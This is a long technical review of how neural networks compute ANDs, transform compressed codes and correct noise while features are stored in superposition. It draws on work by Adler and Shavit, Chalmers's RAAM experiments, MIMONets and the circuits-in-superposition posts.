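The layer just described uses *output channels*, in which each AND has a codeword and both of its inputs write to that codeword. The random subsets in the previous section are in effect *input channels*, in which each input has a codeword and the layer computes an AND wherever two inputs' codewords overlap. An input channel is reusable because the input has the same codeword for every AND it belongs to.

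Whether output channels or input channels work better depends on feature influence, the number of outputs that an input can affect. For example, a layer with the same 100,000 neurons might compute a million ANDs, using about 20 neurons for each. With output channels, an input needs 20 neurons for each of its ANDs. With input channels, it needs about 1,400 neurons however many ANDs it belongs to, because two random codewords must be that large to overlap in about 20 places.

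The table shows the average interference per neuron when two inputs are active, on a scale where an active feature contributes 1. The gate is the inner ReLU.

| Number of inputs | ANDs per input | Channels | Interference at the gate | Interference in the new code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 2 | output | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | input | 5.7 | swamped |
| about 6,700 | 300 | output | 0.16 | 0.7 |
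| about 6,700 | 300 | input | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Input channels fail when there are many inputs with little influence. If a million codewords each use 1,400 neurons, each neuron receives about 14,000 inputs, and the small errors in reading them add up to far more than the signal.

Output channels fail when each input takes part in many ANDs. An input with 300 ANDs writes to about 5,800 neurons. Two such inputs share about 340 neurons by chance, in addition to the 20 that belong to their AND. All of these neurons fire, and they interfere with the readings of the other outputs.

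Adler and Shavit call an input light if it feeds fewer than m′^(1/4) outputs and heavy if it feeds more, which puts the boundary at about 32 outputs for a million ANDs. At the narrowest width their theorem allows, this is roughly where chance coincidences become as numerous as the neurons in a real codeword. ANDs of two light inputs use output channels, and ANDs of two heavy inputs use input channels. In a mixed AND, the heavy input keeps a reusable codeword, and the light input writes only to neurons in its heavy partners' codewords.

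Even this arrangement fails if an input takes part in more than √m′ mixed ANDs, because too many light inputs then share one codeword. There can't be many such inputs, so Adler and Shavit store them without overlap. They also add a neuron that shuts down this part of the layer when two of these inputs are active at once, and the input-channel part then supplies the AND of that pair.

Adler and Shavit expect most features in real models to have low influence, which would make output channels the important case, but they offer no measurements to support this. They also ask whether trained networks do anything similar, which later experiments have investigated in small networks.

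### Whether the fused network decompresses anything

The designer of the layer works with D₀x₀, a list of a million separate readings, but the finished network never computes that list. It contains the products W₀ = C₀D₀ and W₁ = C₁′D₁ and applies each in one step. Adler and Shavit make this point and compare the distinction between constructing the network and using it to that between training and inference.

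*A lay introduction to "On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition"*, a blog post by one of the researchers behind the earlier constructions, describes each weight matrix as containing two parts. One expands the dense code into a long sparse list, and the other computes on the list and compresses it again. This raises the question of whether the network itself contains these parts or whether they exist only in the designer's description.

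Multiplying matrices together sometimes only simplifies how a network is written. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) discusses a small model that spreads 100 features over 1,000 dimensions before its 50 neurons read them. Because there are more dimensions than features, no information is lost, and absorbing the spreading step into the weights gives an equivalent network that works on the 100 features directly. By contrast, Adler and Shavit's layer has more features than dimensions, so the features' separate values do not exist anywhere between one layer and the next.

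The fused layer meets the first section's definition of implicit decompression, but so does any other matrix if the feature directions span the space. In that case, there is a D for which CD is exactly the identity, so any matrix M equals (MC)D and can be described as reading every feature and writing a suitable vector for each. We therefore learn little from a factorization through features unless there is a reason to prefer it over the alternatives.

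The rotation matrix factors through the French, code and bridge directions, but it factors just as well through the same triangle of directions turned by 20° or any other angle. Its four numbers are the same in every case, so they contain no information about which three directions are the features.

A nonlinear step narrows the choice of triangle. On the original triangle, the French-code neuron from the first section, with weights (1, √3) and bias −1, computes its AND exactly as long as at most two features are active. On the triangle turned by 20°, it outputs 0.53 for one feature alone and 0.88 for that feature with another, so it doesn't compute an AND or any other clean logical function. Its outputs are all 0 or 1 for only two triangles, the original and the one pointing the opposite way. On the opposite triangle, the neuron outputs 1 only when one particular feature is active alone.

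So a single threshold reduces infinitely many candidate triangles to two. It doesn't determine which of the two is correct, because French and code active together give the same point in the plane as one feature of the opposite triangle active alone. If the activations usually lie at the corners of the original triangle and only occasionally at the opposite corners, the original features describe them more sparsely. Choosing between the triangles this way requires data about the activations, not just the weights.

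Rounding does something similar in the large layer. It changes a mixture such as 60% of one codeword and 40% of another, so it rules out most alternative sets of directions. But it acts on neurons one at a time and leaves every pattern of 0s and 1s unchanged, including patterns that aren't codewords.

A better argument for the factorization in this case is that it makes the weights much simpler. In the example with two ANDs per input, D₀ has about 20 million nonzero entries and C₀ about 40 million, while their product W₀ has about 770 million. Each of these entries in W₀ is the number of input features stored on one neuron and sent on to another, divided by 20. Someone who knew the codewords could explain all these counts with less than a tenth as many numbers. Factoring doesn't simplify the rotation in this way, since its matrix has only four entries. It wouldn't simplify a random matrix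 either, because the factor MC would be dense.

The argument against calling this decompression is that the network gets none of the usual benefit. A network with a separate unit for each feature could round the million readings before combining them. With one active feature and codewords of 20 neurons, it could then store its million features in 1,000 neurons. A false reading would survive the rounding only if it reached 1/2, and the chance that even one of the million features produces such a reading is below 1 in 100,000. The fused matrix would be useless at that width because its average error would be 400 times as large as the signal.

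The reason, as Adler and Shavit note, is that applying a ReLU to the uncompressed values would take as many ReLUs as there are features. Their network can round only after the errors of many readings have mixed in each neuron, and it needs a much wider code to keep those errors small. "Implicit decompression" therefore fairly describes how the network's weights are organised, but the network never separates the features at any step when it runs. This leaves open whether such organisation is enough to make a feature part of the mechanism.

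## Networks that transform compressed codes as wholes

Adler and Shavit chose their codewords first and then derived weights to fit them. Around 1990, several cognitive scientists instead let networks learn their own compressed codes for sentences. They then trained further networks to operate on those codes, and claimed that the operations never broke the sentences into parts.

They were answering Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued in 1988 that neural networks can't explain the structure of thought. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, which is easy to explain if thoughts consist of symbols that can change places. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that a network could have this ability only by implementing a symbol system. A network that swapped "John" and "the girl" without extracting them would be a counterexample.

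### Packing a sentence into one vector

The codes came from recursive auto-associative memory (RAAM), which Jordan Pollack developed to store sequences and trees in vectors of a fixed length. RAAM consists of two jointly trained networks. The compressor turns several vectors of length n into one vector of the same length, and the reconstructor is trained to recover the originals from it. Because the compressed vector is the same length as each input, the compressor can take it as an input when encoding a larger structure.

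David Chalmers used a RAAM that packs three vectors at a time. He stored "John loves Michael" as JOHN LOVE MICHAEL, which takes one pass through the compressor. The passive sentence has nested parts, MICHAEL (IS LOVE NIL) (BY JOHN NIL), where NIL fills an empty place. Encoding it takes three passes:

1. Compress IS, LOVE and NIL into a vector u.
2. Compress BY, JOHN and NIL into a vector v.
3. Compress MICHAEL, u and v into the code for the whole sentence.

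Decoding runs in reverse: the reconstructor returns MICHAEL, u and v, then unpacks u and v in turn. It also needs a test to distinguish a finished word from a vector that still needs unpacking, as a worked example in Brandeis University's *High-Capacity Recursive Neural Coding* shows.

### Turning active sentences into passive ones

*Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong* (Chalmers, 1990) outlines the best-known experiment with these codes. The vocabulary had five names and five verbs, enough for 125 active sentences and their 125 passives. After training the RAAM, Chalmers trained a second network to turn the code of an active sentence into the code of its passive. He used the reconstructor only at the end, to check the answer. Another network learned the reverse transformation.

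Chalmers tested generalization in two ways. In one test, the RAAM learned codes for all the sentences, but the transforming network trained on only some of the active-passive pairs. The transforming network then got every remaining sentence right. In the other test, the RAAM trained on only a random sample of the sentences, and generalization was limited. Hammerton (1998), in *Exploiting Holistic Computation*, gives a rate of 83% for the experiment, without separating the RAAM's errors from the transforming network's. According to *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*, the limit came mainly from the vectors Chalmers had used for individual words, and different vectors raised generalization to 100%.

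The perfect score is the more relevant result here because it isolates the transforming step. The test was fairly easy, though, because with only five names, a random training sample almost certainly included each one as both subject and object. The network was therefore not tested on names in unfamiliar positions.

Blank, Meeden and Marshall ran similar experiments with a RAAM that packs a sentence one word at a time. One of their networks turned "X chases Y" into "Y flees X". Hammerton reports that such networks succeeded on all the test sentences from the RAAM's training and on 75% of those new to both networks, but each group had only four sentences.

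The same team also trained a network to read all the words from a code at once instead of one by one. Sarah Lawrence College's *Recursive Auto-Associative Memory (RAAM)* reports that the network got every word right for 81% of the sentences held out from its training, and that most errors replaced a noun with another noun or a verb with another verb. A network that transforms codes might therefore read the words internally in the same way, then write them back in a new order.

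### Whether constituents have to be present

The philosophical dispute was about what it takes for a code to have constituents. Tim van Gelder (1990) called a written sentence *concatenative* because it physically contains a copy of each word. He called a code *functionally* compositional if reliable procedures can build it from its constituents and recover them, whether or not it contains copies of them.

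Numbers give a simple example of the functional kind. Let 600 = 2³ × 3¹ × 5² stand for word 3, then word 1, then word 2. Factoring 600 recovers all three words in order, even though the digits 3, 1 and 2 don't appear in it. Van Gelder argued that neural networks could have structured representations of this kind, and that Fodor and Pylyshyn had overlooked the possibility.

Fodor and McLaughlin (1990) replied that recovering a constituent is not enough. In a symbol system, a copy of "John" is present whenever the system represents that John loves the girl, so a process can respond to it. A constituent that someone could extract but isn't present can't cause anything. If the output still depended on that constituent in the right way, that would need some other explanation.

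Chalmers took this to imply that codes without explicit copies of their constituents can't support operations that depend on sentence structure, and he offered his experiment as a counterexample. He conceded that a network that first extracts the words and then rearranges them would only be implementing ordinary symbol processing, so his case depends on the network having no extraction stage.

The experiment shows that a network can respond correctly to structure in a learned code, but not how it does so. Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that the network works because the code contains copies of the words after all, or because the network makes such copies while processing the code. In *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), Niklasson and van Gelder wrote that it was still generally unclear whether models like this met the original challenge.

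### What damage to the codes revealed

Imre Balogh (1994) looked for copies of the words in Chalmers's codes by setting units to zero and decoding the result. As Hammerton recounts, Balogh found that different groups of units, with a little overlap, held the words at different positions in the sentence, and that a separate unit indicated whether the sentence was active or passive. If every word were spread over all the units, damage to any one unit should have affected all the words about equally. Balogh could also manipulate the codes directly, much as one edits a string of symbols.

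Such a layout needs few units in a task this small. Three on/off units can distinguish five words, so nine units can hold three words and a tenth can mark active or passive. With codes like these, the transforming network mostly has to move the contents of one group of units to another, and Fodor and McLaughlin can accept that the constituents were present.

Balogh concluded that Chalmers had not demonstrated holistic computation. Hammerton disagreed because he thought Balogh and his opponents had confused a property of the code with a property of the process. Hammerton defined holistic computation as any process that can "act on all the constituents of an object simultaneously, without requiring search". By this definition Chalmers succeeded, since his network operates on the whole code in parallel.

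A parallel computer that moves every entry of a list at once also meets Hammerton's definition, even if each entry has its own slot, and Hammerton accepts this consequence. The definition is useful to an engineer who wants to avoid searching through a data structure. It doesn't help decide whether a network decompresses its features, because a layer with one unit per feature would also qualify.

Balogh damaged the codes but not the hidden units of the transforming network, where any extraction would take place. A direct test would be to search those units for a value that tracks one word regardless of the others, change it, and check whether only the corresponding word in the output changes. Without such a test, the experiment is compatible with both implicit decompression and a holistic operation.

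Hammerton also tried to repeat the experiment with the one-word-at-a-time RAAM and concluded that the network was less effective for this purpose than it had first seemed.

### What a linear map can do to a sum

Making a sentence passive takes less computation than it might seem. Suppose the code is a sum with one vector for each word in its position, such as "John as subject", "love as verb" and "Michael as object". A linear map M acts on each term separately:

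M(John₁ + love₂ + Michael₃) = M John₁ + M love₂ + M Michael₃

With five possible words in each of three positions, there are fifteen such vectors. If they are linearly independent, one matrix can map each one to the vector for the same word in its position in the passive sentence. The same matrix then transforms the codes for all 125 sentences without separating any of them into words. RAAM codes are not exactly sums, because the compressor is nonlinear, but Voegtlin and Dominey describe a version with linear units in *Linear Recursive Distributed Representations*, designed to generalize better to new combinations.

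So the passive task, like the permutations in the previous section, moves constituents without combining them. But checking whether the subject and object are the same person needs a nonlinear step, just as the ANDs did. In a code of this kind, "John loves John" and "Michael loves Michael" together contain the same terms as "John loves Michael" and "Michael loves John", so any linear reading gives the two pairs the same total. No threshold can therefore have both sentences of the first pair above it and both sentences of the second pair below it.

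Hammerton cites results from Stan Kwasny and Barry Kalman that may reflect this difference. Their network detected whether a sequence code contained particular symbols 90% of the time, but only 60% of the time for a particular subsequence, which depends on several symbols together. The lower figure could also have other causes.

Even moving constituents can go wrong if the map can't treat the terms differently. Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations mark positions by *binding*, an operation that combines two vectors into a third of the same length. The binding operation is circular convolution, written ⊗:

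(x ⊗ y)ⱼ = Σₖ xₖ y₍ⱼ₋ₖ₎, with the index j − k wrapping round at the end of the vector

With p as a random vector and p² short for p ⊗ p, the sequence a, b, c, d becomes

t = a + p ⊗ b + p² ⊗ c + p³ ⊗ d

Another vector, p*, approximately undoes binding with p. Hammerton proposes to exchange b and d by convolving t with p³ ⊗ p* + p ⊗ (p³)*. If p* cancels p exactly, this equals p² + (p*)², which moves every item both two places forward and two places back. The four positions end up holding c, d, a, b, and four other terms fall outside them. Hammerton gives the result as a, d, c, b, but a and c can't stay where they are, because the convolution shifts all the terms alike. Unrelated position vectors would not help, since a and c would turn into noise. A general matrix can treat the terms separately if their vectors are different enough, which is how the fused matrices work.

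### Several images in one pass

Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2023), in *MIMONets*, applied binding to much larger networks, with the aim of processing several inputs for the price of one. They also call this computation in superposition, but what they superpose is whole inputs, not features of a single input, and the network applies the same function to each. Their image classifier, MIMOConv, works as follows:

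1. Each image passes through the first layer alone, which produces 64 values at every pixel.
2. The network binds those values to a random key, a different one for each image, and adds the bound images together.
3. The remaining convolutional layers process the sum as if it were one image.
4. At the end, a learned matrix for each key extracts the result for the corresponding image, and a shared final layer classifies it.

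If the layers in step 3 were linear, the output for the sum would be exactly the sum of the outputs. With a ReLU, the two can differ. Suppose a neuron receives 1 from one image and −1 from another. Processed separately, the images give ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) = 1, but together they give ReLU(0) = 0.

Menet and colleagues reduce the problem with a modified ReLU that multiplies negative inputs by a learned number α instead of setting them to zero. In the example, the separate outputs now add up to 1 − α, while the joint output is still 0, so the error shrinks as α approaches 1. At α = 1 the error disappears, but the function is then linear, so the layers together can compute only what a single matrix could. The network needs some nonlinearity to recognise images, but too much makes it harder to keep them apart.

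They also use wide layers, in which random keys are nearly perpendicular, and penalise weights that change the dot products between vectors. The penalty helps keep images in nearly perpendicular directions from layer to layer if they start out that way.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 categories. It also gives the amount of computation per image, in billions of multiply-and-add operations.

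| Network | Images per pass | Cost per image | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 1 | 5.25 | 96.82% | 81.62% |
| Standard network with the penalty | 1 | 5.25 | 97.31% | 82.38% |
| MIMOConv | 1 | 5.34 | 97.49% | 83.19% |
| MIMOConv | 2 | 2.67 | 96.93% | 82.30% |
| MIMOConv | 4 | 1.33 | 95.58% | 78.44% |

When processing two images at once, MIMOConv is slightly more accurate than the standard network and uses about half the computation. The gain in accuracy probably comes from the penalty and not from superposition, because the standard network is more accurate than MIMOConv when trained with the same penalty. On CIFAR-100, MIMOConv is 0.9 percentage points less accurate with two images than its single-image version, and 4.75 points less accurate with four. With sixteen handwritten digits at once, a smaller version reached 80.4% accuracy, compared with 52.9% for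 DataMUX, an earlier system of the same kind.

These figures don't show how the network keeps the images separate. Every neuron might process all of the images, or training might have partly divided the neurons among the keys, so that one wide network behaves like several narrow ones.

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have a further difficulty. Attention, the step that moves information between positions in a text, compares two positions with a dot product, which gives a single score. If two texts are superposed, their scores add up. Scores of 3 and 0 then give the same total as 0 and 3, so later steps can't recover which text the 3 came from. Menet and colleagues think this is why DataMUX scored only 20% and 6% on two synthetic tasks with two inputs at once. Their own transformer, MIMOFormer, uses a form of attention that doesn't reduce each comparison to one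 number, and it scored 96.5% and 99.4%.

MIMOFormer comes in two versions. One superposes the inputs only during attention and processes them individually for the rest of each layer. The other, which is faster, also keeps them superposed through the block of ordinary neurons that follows attention. Menet and colleagues compared the two on five tasks with long inputs, using one-layer models. The same model without superposition averaged 60.9%. With the smaller number of superposed inputs, the first version averaged 59.9% and the second 57.1%. With the larger number, they averaged 56.4% and 47.8%, so the gap between them grew from about 3 percentage points to more than 8.

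## Removing noise so that many layers can be chained

A network that keeps its values superposed from one layer to the next also passes on its errors. In the AND neuron ReLU(r₁ + r₂ − 1), two readings that are each 0.01 too high produce an output that is 0.02 too high. If later layers take ANDs of these outputs, the error can double each time, reaching 0.64 after six layers.

Sharing neurons makes errors grow in a second way. Suppose a layer reads m features from n neurons and writes them back in a new random code. Each neuron then accumulates the reading errors of every feature written to it. Averaging over a codeword removes part of this noise, but the typical error still grows by a factor of about √(1 + m/n). With four features per neuron, the error more than doubles at every layer, even if the layer only re-encodes the features.

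### What a feature needs to survive another step

The first section mentioned a theorem by Hänni and colleagues that two linearly separable features may have an AND that no further ReLU layer can make separable. The theorem is correct, but the example in its proof doesn't work. The inputs are the points of a square, with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, and the features are "x₁ > 0" and "x₂ > 0". The proof sketch claims that any function separating "both" from the rest would have to be infinitely steep. But the smaller of x₁ and x₂ is positive exactly when both are, and three ReLU neurons can compute it:

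min(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Changing the second feature to "x₂ ≥ 0" fixes the proof. The point (0, 1) lacks the first feature, but points with both features lie arbitrarily close to it, while (1, 0) has both features, but points that lack the second lie arbitrarily close to it. Because a layer's output varies continuously with its input, no read-off can put (1, 0) above (0, 1) while keeping all the other points in the correct order.

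This depends on inputs that lie exactly on a boundary. For any finite list of inputs, three neurons like those above make the AND of two separable features separable, once each reading has its own threshold subtracted. But separable features can leave little room for noise. If the readings are 0.49 and 0.51, as in the first section, an error of just over 0.01 can make an absent feature look present. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) prove in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* that the best linear rule for a feature tolerates any disturbance smaller than half the distance between the activations with the feature and those without it, where each set includes all mixtures of its members. That distance can be arbitrarily small even when the feature is separable.

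ε-linear features do leave room, as long as ε is below 1/4. If ε is 0.1, the sum u = r₁ + r₂ − 1 is at least 0.8 with both features present and at most 0.2 otherwise, so two neurons can compute

(ReLU(u − 0.2) − ReLU(u − 0.8)) / 0.6

which is exactly 0 or 1 and can serve as an input to further ANDs. But this uses two neurons for each AND, and a layer in superposition has fewer neurons than features. The features have to share the neurons that remove the noise.

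### Rounding to the nearest whole number

The error-correction layer of Hänni and colleagues does this in three steps:

1. Read all m features with their current read-off vectors.
2. Write each reading to a new random codeword of about √(n/s) neurons, with a random sign, + or −, for each neuron in the codeword.
3. Round every neuron to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2.

The first two steps apply a read matrix and then a write matrix, and the network contains only their product, as in Adler and Shavit's layers. The third step applies a staircase function, built from eight ReLUs, to each neuron's value. One stair is 3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3), which is 0 up to x = 1/3 and 1 from x = 2/3 onwards. The staircase maps any value within 1/3 of a whole number in its range to exactly that number.

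Whole numbers are the right targets because, without errors, each neuron would hold a sum of +1s and −1s from the active features' codewords. The range goes up to 2 because two active codewords sometimes share a neuron, but three rarely do.

For example, with a million neurons and four million features, of which four are active, each codeword has about 500 neurons and each neuron belongs to about 2,000 codewords. The typical reading error is about 0.002. The 2,000 errors arriving at a neuron have random signs, so they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.09. This is well below 1/3, and only about one neuron in 5,000 is more than 1/3 away from its whole number.

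The table shows the typical reading error across layers, with and without the rounding step, when each layer rewrites the features in a new code. It assumes the errors at each neuron are independent.

| Layer | Without rounding | With rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.056 | 0.002 |
| 7 | 0.28 | 0.002 |
| 9 | 1.4 | 0.002 |

By the ninth layer, the uncorrected error is larger than the signal. The remaining 0.002 in the last column is interference between the new codewords. Every new code introduces some interference, and no choice of code could remove it completely. Borobia and colleagues show that when features greatly outnumber neurons, any set of linear read-offs has a largest error of at least about 1/√n, even with only one feature active. In this example, that minimum is about 0.0009.

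The correction works only on small errors. In the same example, an incoming error of 0.003 shrinks to about 0.002, but one of 0.005 grows to nearly 0.007 because too many neurons go past 1/3. The AND layers between corrections must therefore add little noise.

The noise is larger in narrower layers. With 10,000 neurons and the same four features per neuron, the noise at each neuron is about 0.28, and it exceeds 1/3 at nearly a quarter of the neurons. In general, the noise at a neuron is about s^(1/4)·√m / n^(3/4). For a fixed s, it stays small only if m is well below n^(3/2), or equivalently, if n is well above m^(2/3).

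### Circuits of any depth

Hänni and colleagues run deep Boolean circuits by alternating AND layers with correction layers. Their theorem covers circuits with m gates per layer, at most two inputs per gate, and a depth L of up to any fixed power of m. For each such circuit, there is a network of depth 2L and width Õ(m^(2/3)s²) that ε-linearly represents the circuit's outputs. Among inputs for which at most s values are true at every layer of the circuit, the fraction on which the network fails shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/m.

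The sparsity condition excludes many circuits. A NOT gate on a rarely active feature is almost always true, so a layer can't contain many such gates. For a circuit a million gates wide, m^(2/3) is 10,000, but the s² factor raises the width to 160,000 with four true values per layer and to a million with ten. At ten, the network saves nothing over using one neuron per gate, even before logarithmic factors.

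The published proof is incomplete. The main text sketches it in a few sentences, and the appendix proves some of the results it needs but not the theorem. The sketch uses the AND layer from the universal AND task, which computes the AND of every pair, but a circuit layer needs only about m chosen ANDs. The appendix has a separate theorem for chosen ANDs. Its proof splits the pairs into balanced groups, because an input that feeds very many gates causes too much interference. However, the appendix states without proof that such a split exists. Elsewhere it has working notes in place of arguments. These gaps don't suggest that the theorem is wrong, but they make it less secure than the single-layer results.

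Some support comes from Adler and Shavit, whose narrower layers can also be chained to any depth. Their rounding restores the stored vector exactly, whereas Hänni and colleagues' correction leaves an error of about 1/√n. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the staircase, when it succeeds, also leaves the correct whole number on every neuron. The error appears only when someone reads the features linearly, and linear reading can't be exact in any code with more features than neurons. Borobia and colleagues point out that a threshold on the same readings can still identify the active features perfectly.

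The two designs differ in width because their codewords differ in length. In the example above, codewords of 20 neurons instead of 500 would put each neuron in only 80 codewords and reduce its noise from 0.09 to about 0.02. But one neuron shared with an active feature would then cause a false reading of 1/20 instead of 1/500. That error would violate an ε-linear guarantee with ε near 1/√n, but in Adler and Shavit's network the next rounding step removes it. Their design is narrow only when few features are active, because the network size it needs grows exponentially with the number of active features.

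### Packing whole networks into a larger one

Rounding works because the correct values are whole numbers. It would ruin a feature whose correct value is 0.4, and Hänni and colleagues list the restriction to binary features as a limitation. Networks that compute with continuous values need another way to suppress noise.

In *Circuits in Superposition* (2024), Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research proposed superposing whole small networks instead of single gates. They call these small networks circuits, and each can perform any task. The large network can hold more circuits than would fit side by side, as long as only a few receive a non-zero input at a time.

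In this design, each circuit reads from and writes to a random subspace of a vector that all the layers share. Because the subspaces overlap, an inactive circuit picks up some input meant for others. Circuits also share neurons, so a neuron can receive conflicting inputs when two of its circuits are active together. To limit these errors, many neurons of the large network carry copies of each circuit neuron, and averaging over the copies recovers the correct value if most of them are undisturbed.

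The calculation was right for one layer but not for several. A commenter on the post warned that the noise compounds too quickly from layer to layer. Linda Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) confirmed this in *Circuits in Superposition 2* and replaced the construction.

#### Assigning circuits to neurons

The new version has T circuits, each d neurons wide, in a network n neurons wide, with at most s circuits active at once. It assigns neurons as follows:

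1. Divide each layer of the large network into d groups of n/d neurons. The first neuron of every circuit goes into the first group, the second into the second group, and so on. Neurons of the same circuit, which are often active together, therefore never share a neuron of the large network.
2. Within its group, give each circuit neuron S evenly spaced neurons to carry its copies. The spacings are chosen by their prime factors, so that two circuits never have more than one neuron in common in any group.
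3. Shuffle the assignments at every layer, so that no circuit keeps the same neighbours.

The weight matrix of the large network is then a sum with one term for each circuit:

W = E₁w₁U₁ + E₂w₂U₂ + … + E_T w_T U_T

For circuit t, the matrix Uₜ averages the copies to recover the circuit's d values, wₜ contains the circuit's weights, and Eₜ copies the results to the circuit's neurons in the next layer.

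A network with 10,000 neurons can fit only 1,000 circuits side by side if each circuit is 10 neurons wide. Suppose it instead holds 10,000 circuits, with five copies of each circuit's neurons. Each neuron of the large network then belongs to 50 circuits, and each circuit shares neurons with about 250 others. An active circuit leaks a fifth of its values into each of those circuits.

#### Keeping inactive circuits quiet

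The leak causes harm one layer later because an inactive circuit's weights are still part of W. These weights turn the leaked values into new signals and send them to the circuit's neurons, some of which also belong to active circuits. If nothing stops this, the error grows by a factor of about √(Td/n) per layer, or about 3.2 in the example.

Linsefors and Bushnaq block most of the noise with the flat part of the ReLU. They require the neurons of every inactive circuit to stay at zero despite a little noise, which takes a negative bias. A neuron that serves only inactive circuits then passes nothing on. With two active circuits in the example, all but 100 of the 10,000 neurons block noise.

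For active circuits, the error at layer l is about √((l − 1)sTd²/n²), leaving out constant factors. In the example, it is 0.14 at the second layer and 0.42 at the tenth. Without suppression, it would also be 0.14 at the second layer but would reach 1.4 by the fourth. Suppression makes the error grow much more slowly, but it still accumulates because nothing in the design resets it the way rounding does for binary features.

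Noise remains even when only one circuit is active. The first layer has no interference, because no other circuit is active to cause it. But the active circuit leaks into its inactive neighbours, and their weights feed the leak back as noise in the second layer, where the error is about 0.1.

Experiments with a single layer can therefore fail to reveal the problem at all. Linsefors trained small one-layer networks and reports that the circuits were limited to a few neurons each only when she added noise to the inputs, to imitate the conditions in a later layer. She calls the result preliminary and doubts that her loss function was the right one for encouraging superposition.

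Neurons in real networks can be active more often than in this design. In GPT-2, an early language model, they are active about 20% of the time, compared with at most 1% in the example. Linsefors and Bushnaq note that two active neurons can block noise together, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is constant above 1 as well as below 0. They still expect each circuit to use only a small share of the neurons, since any neuron that passes a circuit's signal also passes noise.

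The theory leaves some practical problems unsolved. When Linsefors built a small example by hand, she found that the details of how circuits resist noise mattered more than the general argument suggests. In *Rotations in Superposition*, a later post in the series, each circuit uses six pairs of neurons to carry an extra signal indicating whether it is on. More pairs would make the signal more reliable, but adding them would have made some circuits overlap in more than one neuron.

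#### Why the parameter count sets the limit

The error formula contains the ratio Td²/n². Each circuit has d² weights per layer and the large network has n², so this is the ratio of the number of weights in all the circuits to the number in the network. In the example, it is one million to 100 million. By this formula, 400 circuits of width 50 cause as much noise as 10,000 circuits of width 10, because both sets have a million weights per layer, even though the wider circuits have a fifth as many neurons in total.

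For every circuit to stay accurate on every input, and not just on average, T can be at most of order n²/(s²d²), up to logarithmic factors. The original post by Apollo Research had also concluded that the number of parameters sets the limit, and the correction didn't change that. One argument for this limit doesn't depend on the construction. Specifying a circuit takes a certain amount of information, and the large network's weights have to contain that information for every circuit, so independent circuits can't have more parameters in total than the network has, even though features can outnumber neurons.

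### Whether correction decompresses the features

Correction depends on which features the network has, although no single neuron holds a feature's value. In the earlier example with a million neurons, suppose French is inactive and someone adds its entire codeword to the activations, changing about 500 neurons by 1 each. The correction layer reads French as present and writes it at full strength in the new code. Changing 500 randomly chosen neurons by 1, up or down at random, is an equally large disturbance, but it changes each feature's reading by only about 0.001. The effect adds up to less than 0.05 at each neuron of the next code, so rounding removes it.

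The network therefore treats the French direction differently from a random direction of the same length. It preserves its own features and erases almost everything else, and someone could discover this by disturbing the activations without knowing the code in advance. This difference is stronger evidence for the features than a factorization of the weights alone, because the triangle's rotation can be factored using many sets of directions.

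This noise removal is still implicit decompression. Each neuron rounds a sum of readings from about 2,000 features, not the value of a single feature such as French. The value of French becomes clean again because about 500 of these neurons all round to the correct number. Removing one of them weakens about 2,000 features by 0.2% each without eliminating any.

The circuit construction suggests treating a whole circuit, rather than a single feature, as the unit of analysis. The weight matrix is a sum with a separate term for each circuit, and a circuit's internal values need not correspond to individual features. Apollo Research saw this as a possible way to decompose trained networks, by looking for a similar sum in their weights. But a matrix can be written as a sum in many ways, and the terms are known here only because someone built the network from them.

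A reader of *Rotations in Superposition* suggested a compromise between implicit and explicit decompression. The network would have T extra on/off neurons, one per circuit, to record which circuits are active before much noise has built up in the signal. The circuits' internal values would stay in superposition. In the example with 10,000 circuits, this would take 10,000 extra neurons, as many as the whole layer has, while a separate unit for every circuit neuron would take 100,000.

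## How many functions a layer of a given width can compute

The number of weights in a network, not the number of neurons, limits how many circuits can be packed into it. Adler and Shavit prove a similar limit for ANDs and permutations of features. A layer of n neurons that must be able to compute any list of such functions can handle at most on the order of n²/log n of them. But a layer can store exponentially many features, as long as few are active at once.

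For example, suppose two features are active at a time, and the dot product of any two feature directions is between −0.3 and 0.3. An absent feature then has a reading of at most 0.6 and a present one of at least 0.7, so a threshold separates them. About e^(0.0225n) random directions can satisfy this condition. The table compares this number with the upper limit on computing, for one square layer with 8 bits per weight and as many ANDs as input features.

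| Neurons | Features that random directions can store | ANDs the layer can compute, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 billion | 231,000 |
| 2,000 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 835,000 |
| 4,000 | 10³⁹ | 3 million |

Doubling the number of neurons squares the number of features in storage but multiplies the number of ANDs by less than four.

The gap is so large because a stored vector only has to record which features are active on the current input. Picking out two of 6 billion features takes 64 bits, and 1,000 neurons with 8-bit activations hold 8,000 bits. A layer that computes functions, however, needs weights that specify every function, including those that are false on nearly every input. Reading a stored vector does require knowing all 6 billion directions, and any random directions will do, so a short program can generate them. But the weights of a layer that computes a particular list of ANDs can't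 be arbitrary, because they have to specify that list.

### Counting the possible tasks

The proof treats the weights as a message that specifies which task the network performs. Suppose the task is a list of 1,000 ANDs over 1,000 features. The first AND can be any of 499,500 pairs, the second any of the remaining 499,499, and so on, so there are about 2^18,929 possible lists. Weights with b bits in total have at most 2^b settings, and each setting computes only one list. A network design that can compute every list therefore needs about 18,900 bits in its weights.

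At 8 bits per weight, this comes to 2,367 weights. A single square layer needs at least 49 neurons to have that many, because 48 × 48 is 2,304. With 16 bits per weight, or with two layers instead of one, the minimum falls to 35 neurons. With unlimited precision there would be no minimum, since one weight could encode the whole list in its digits.

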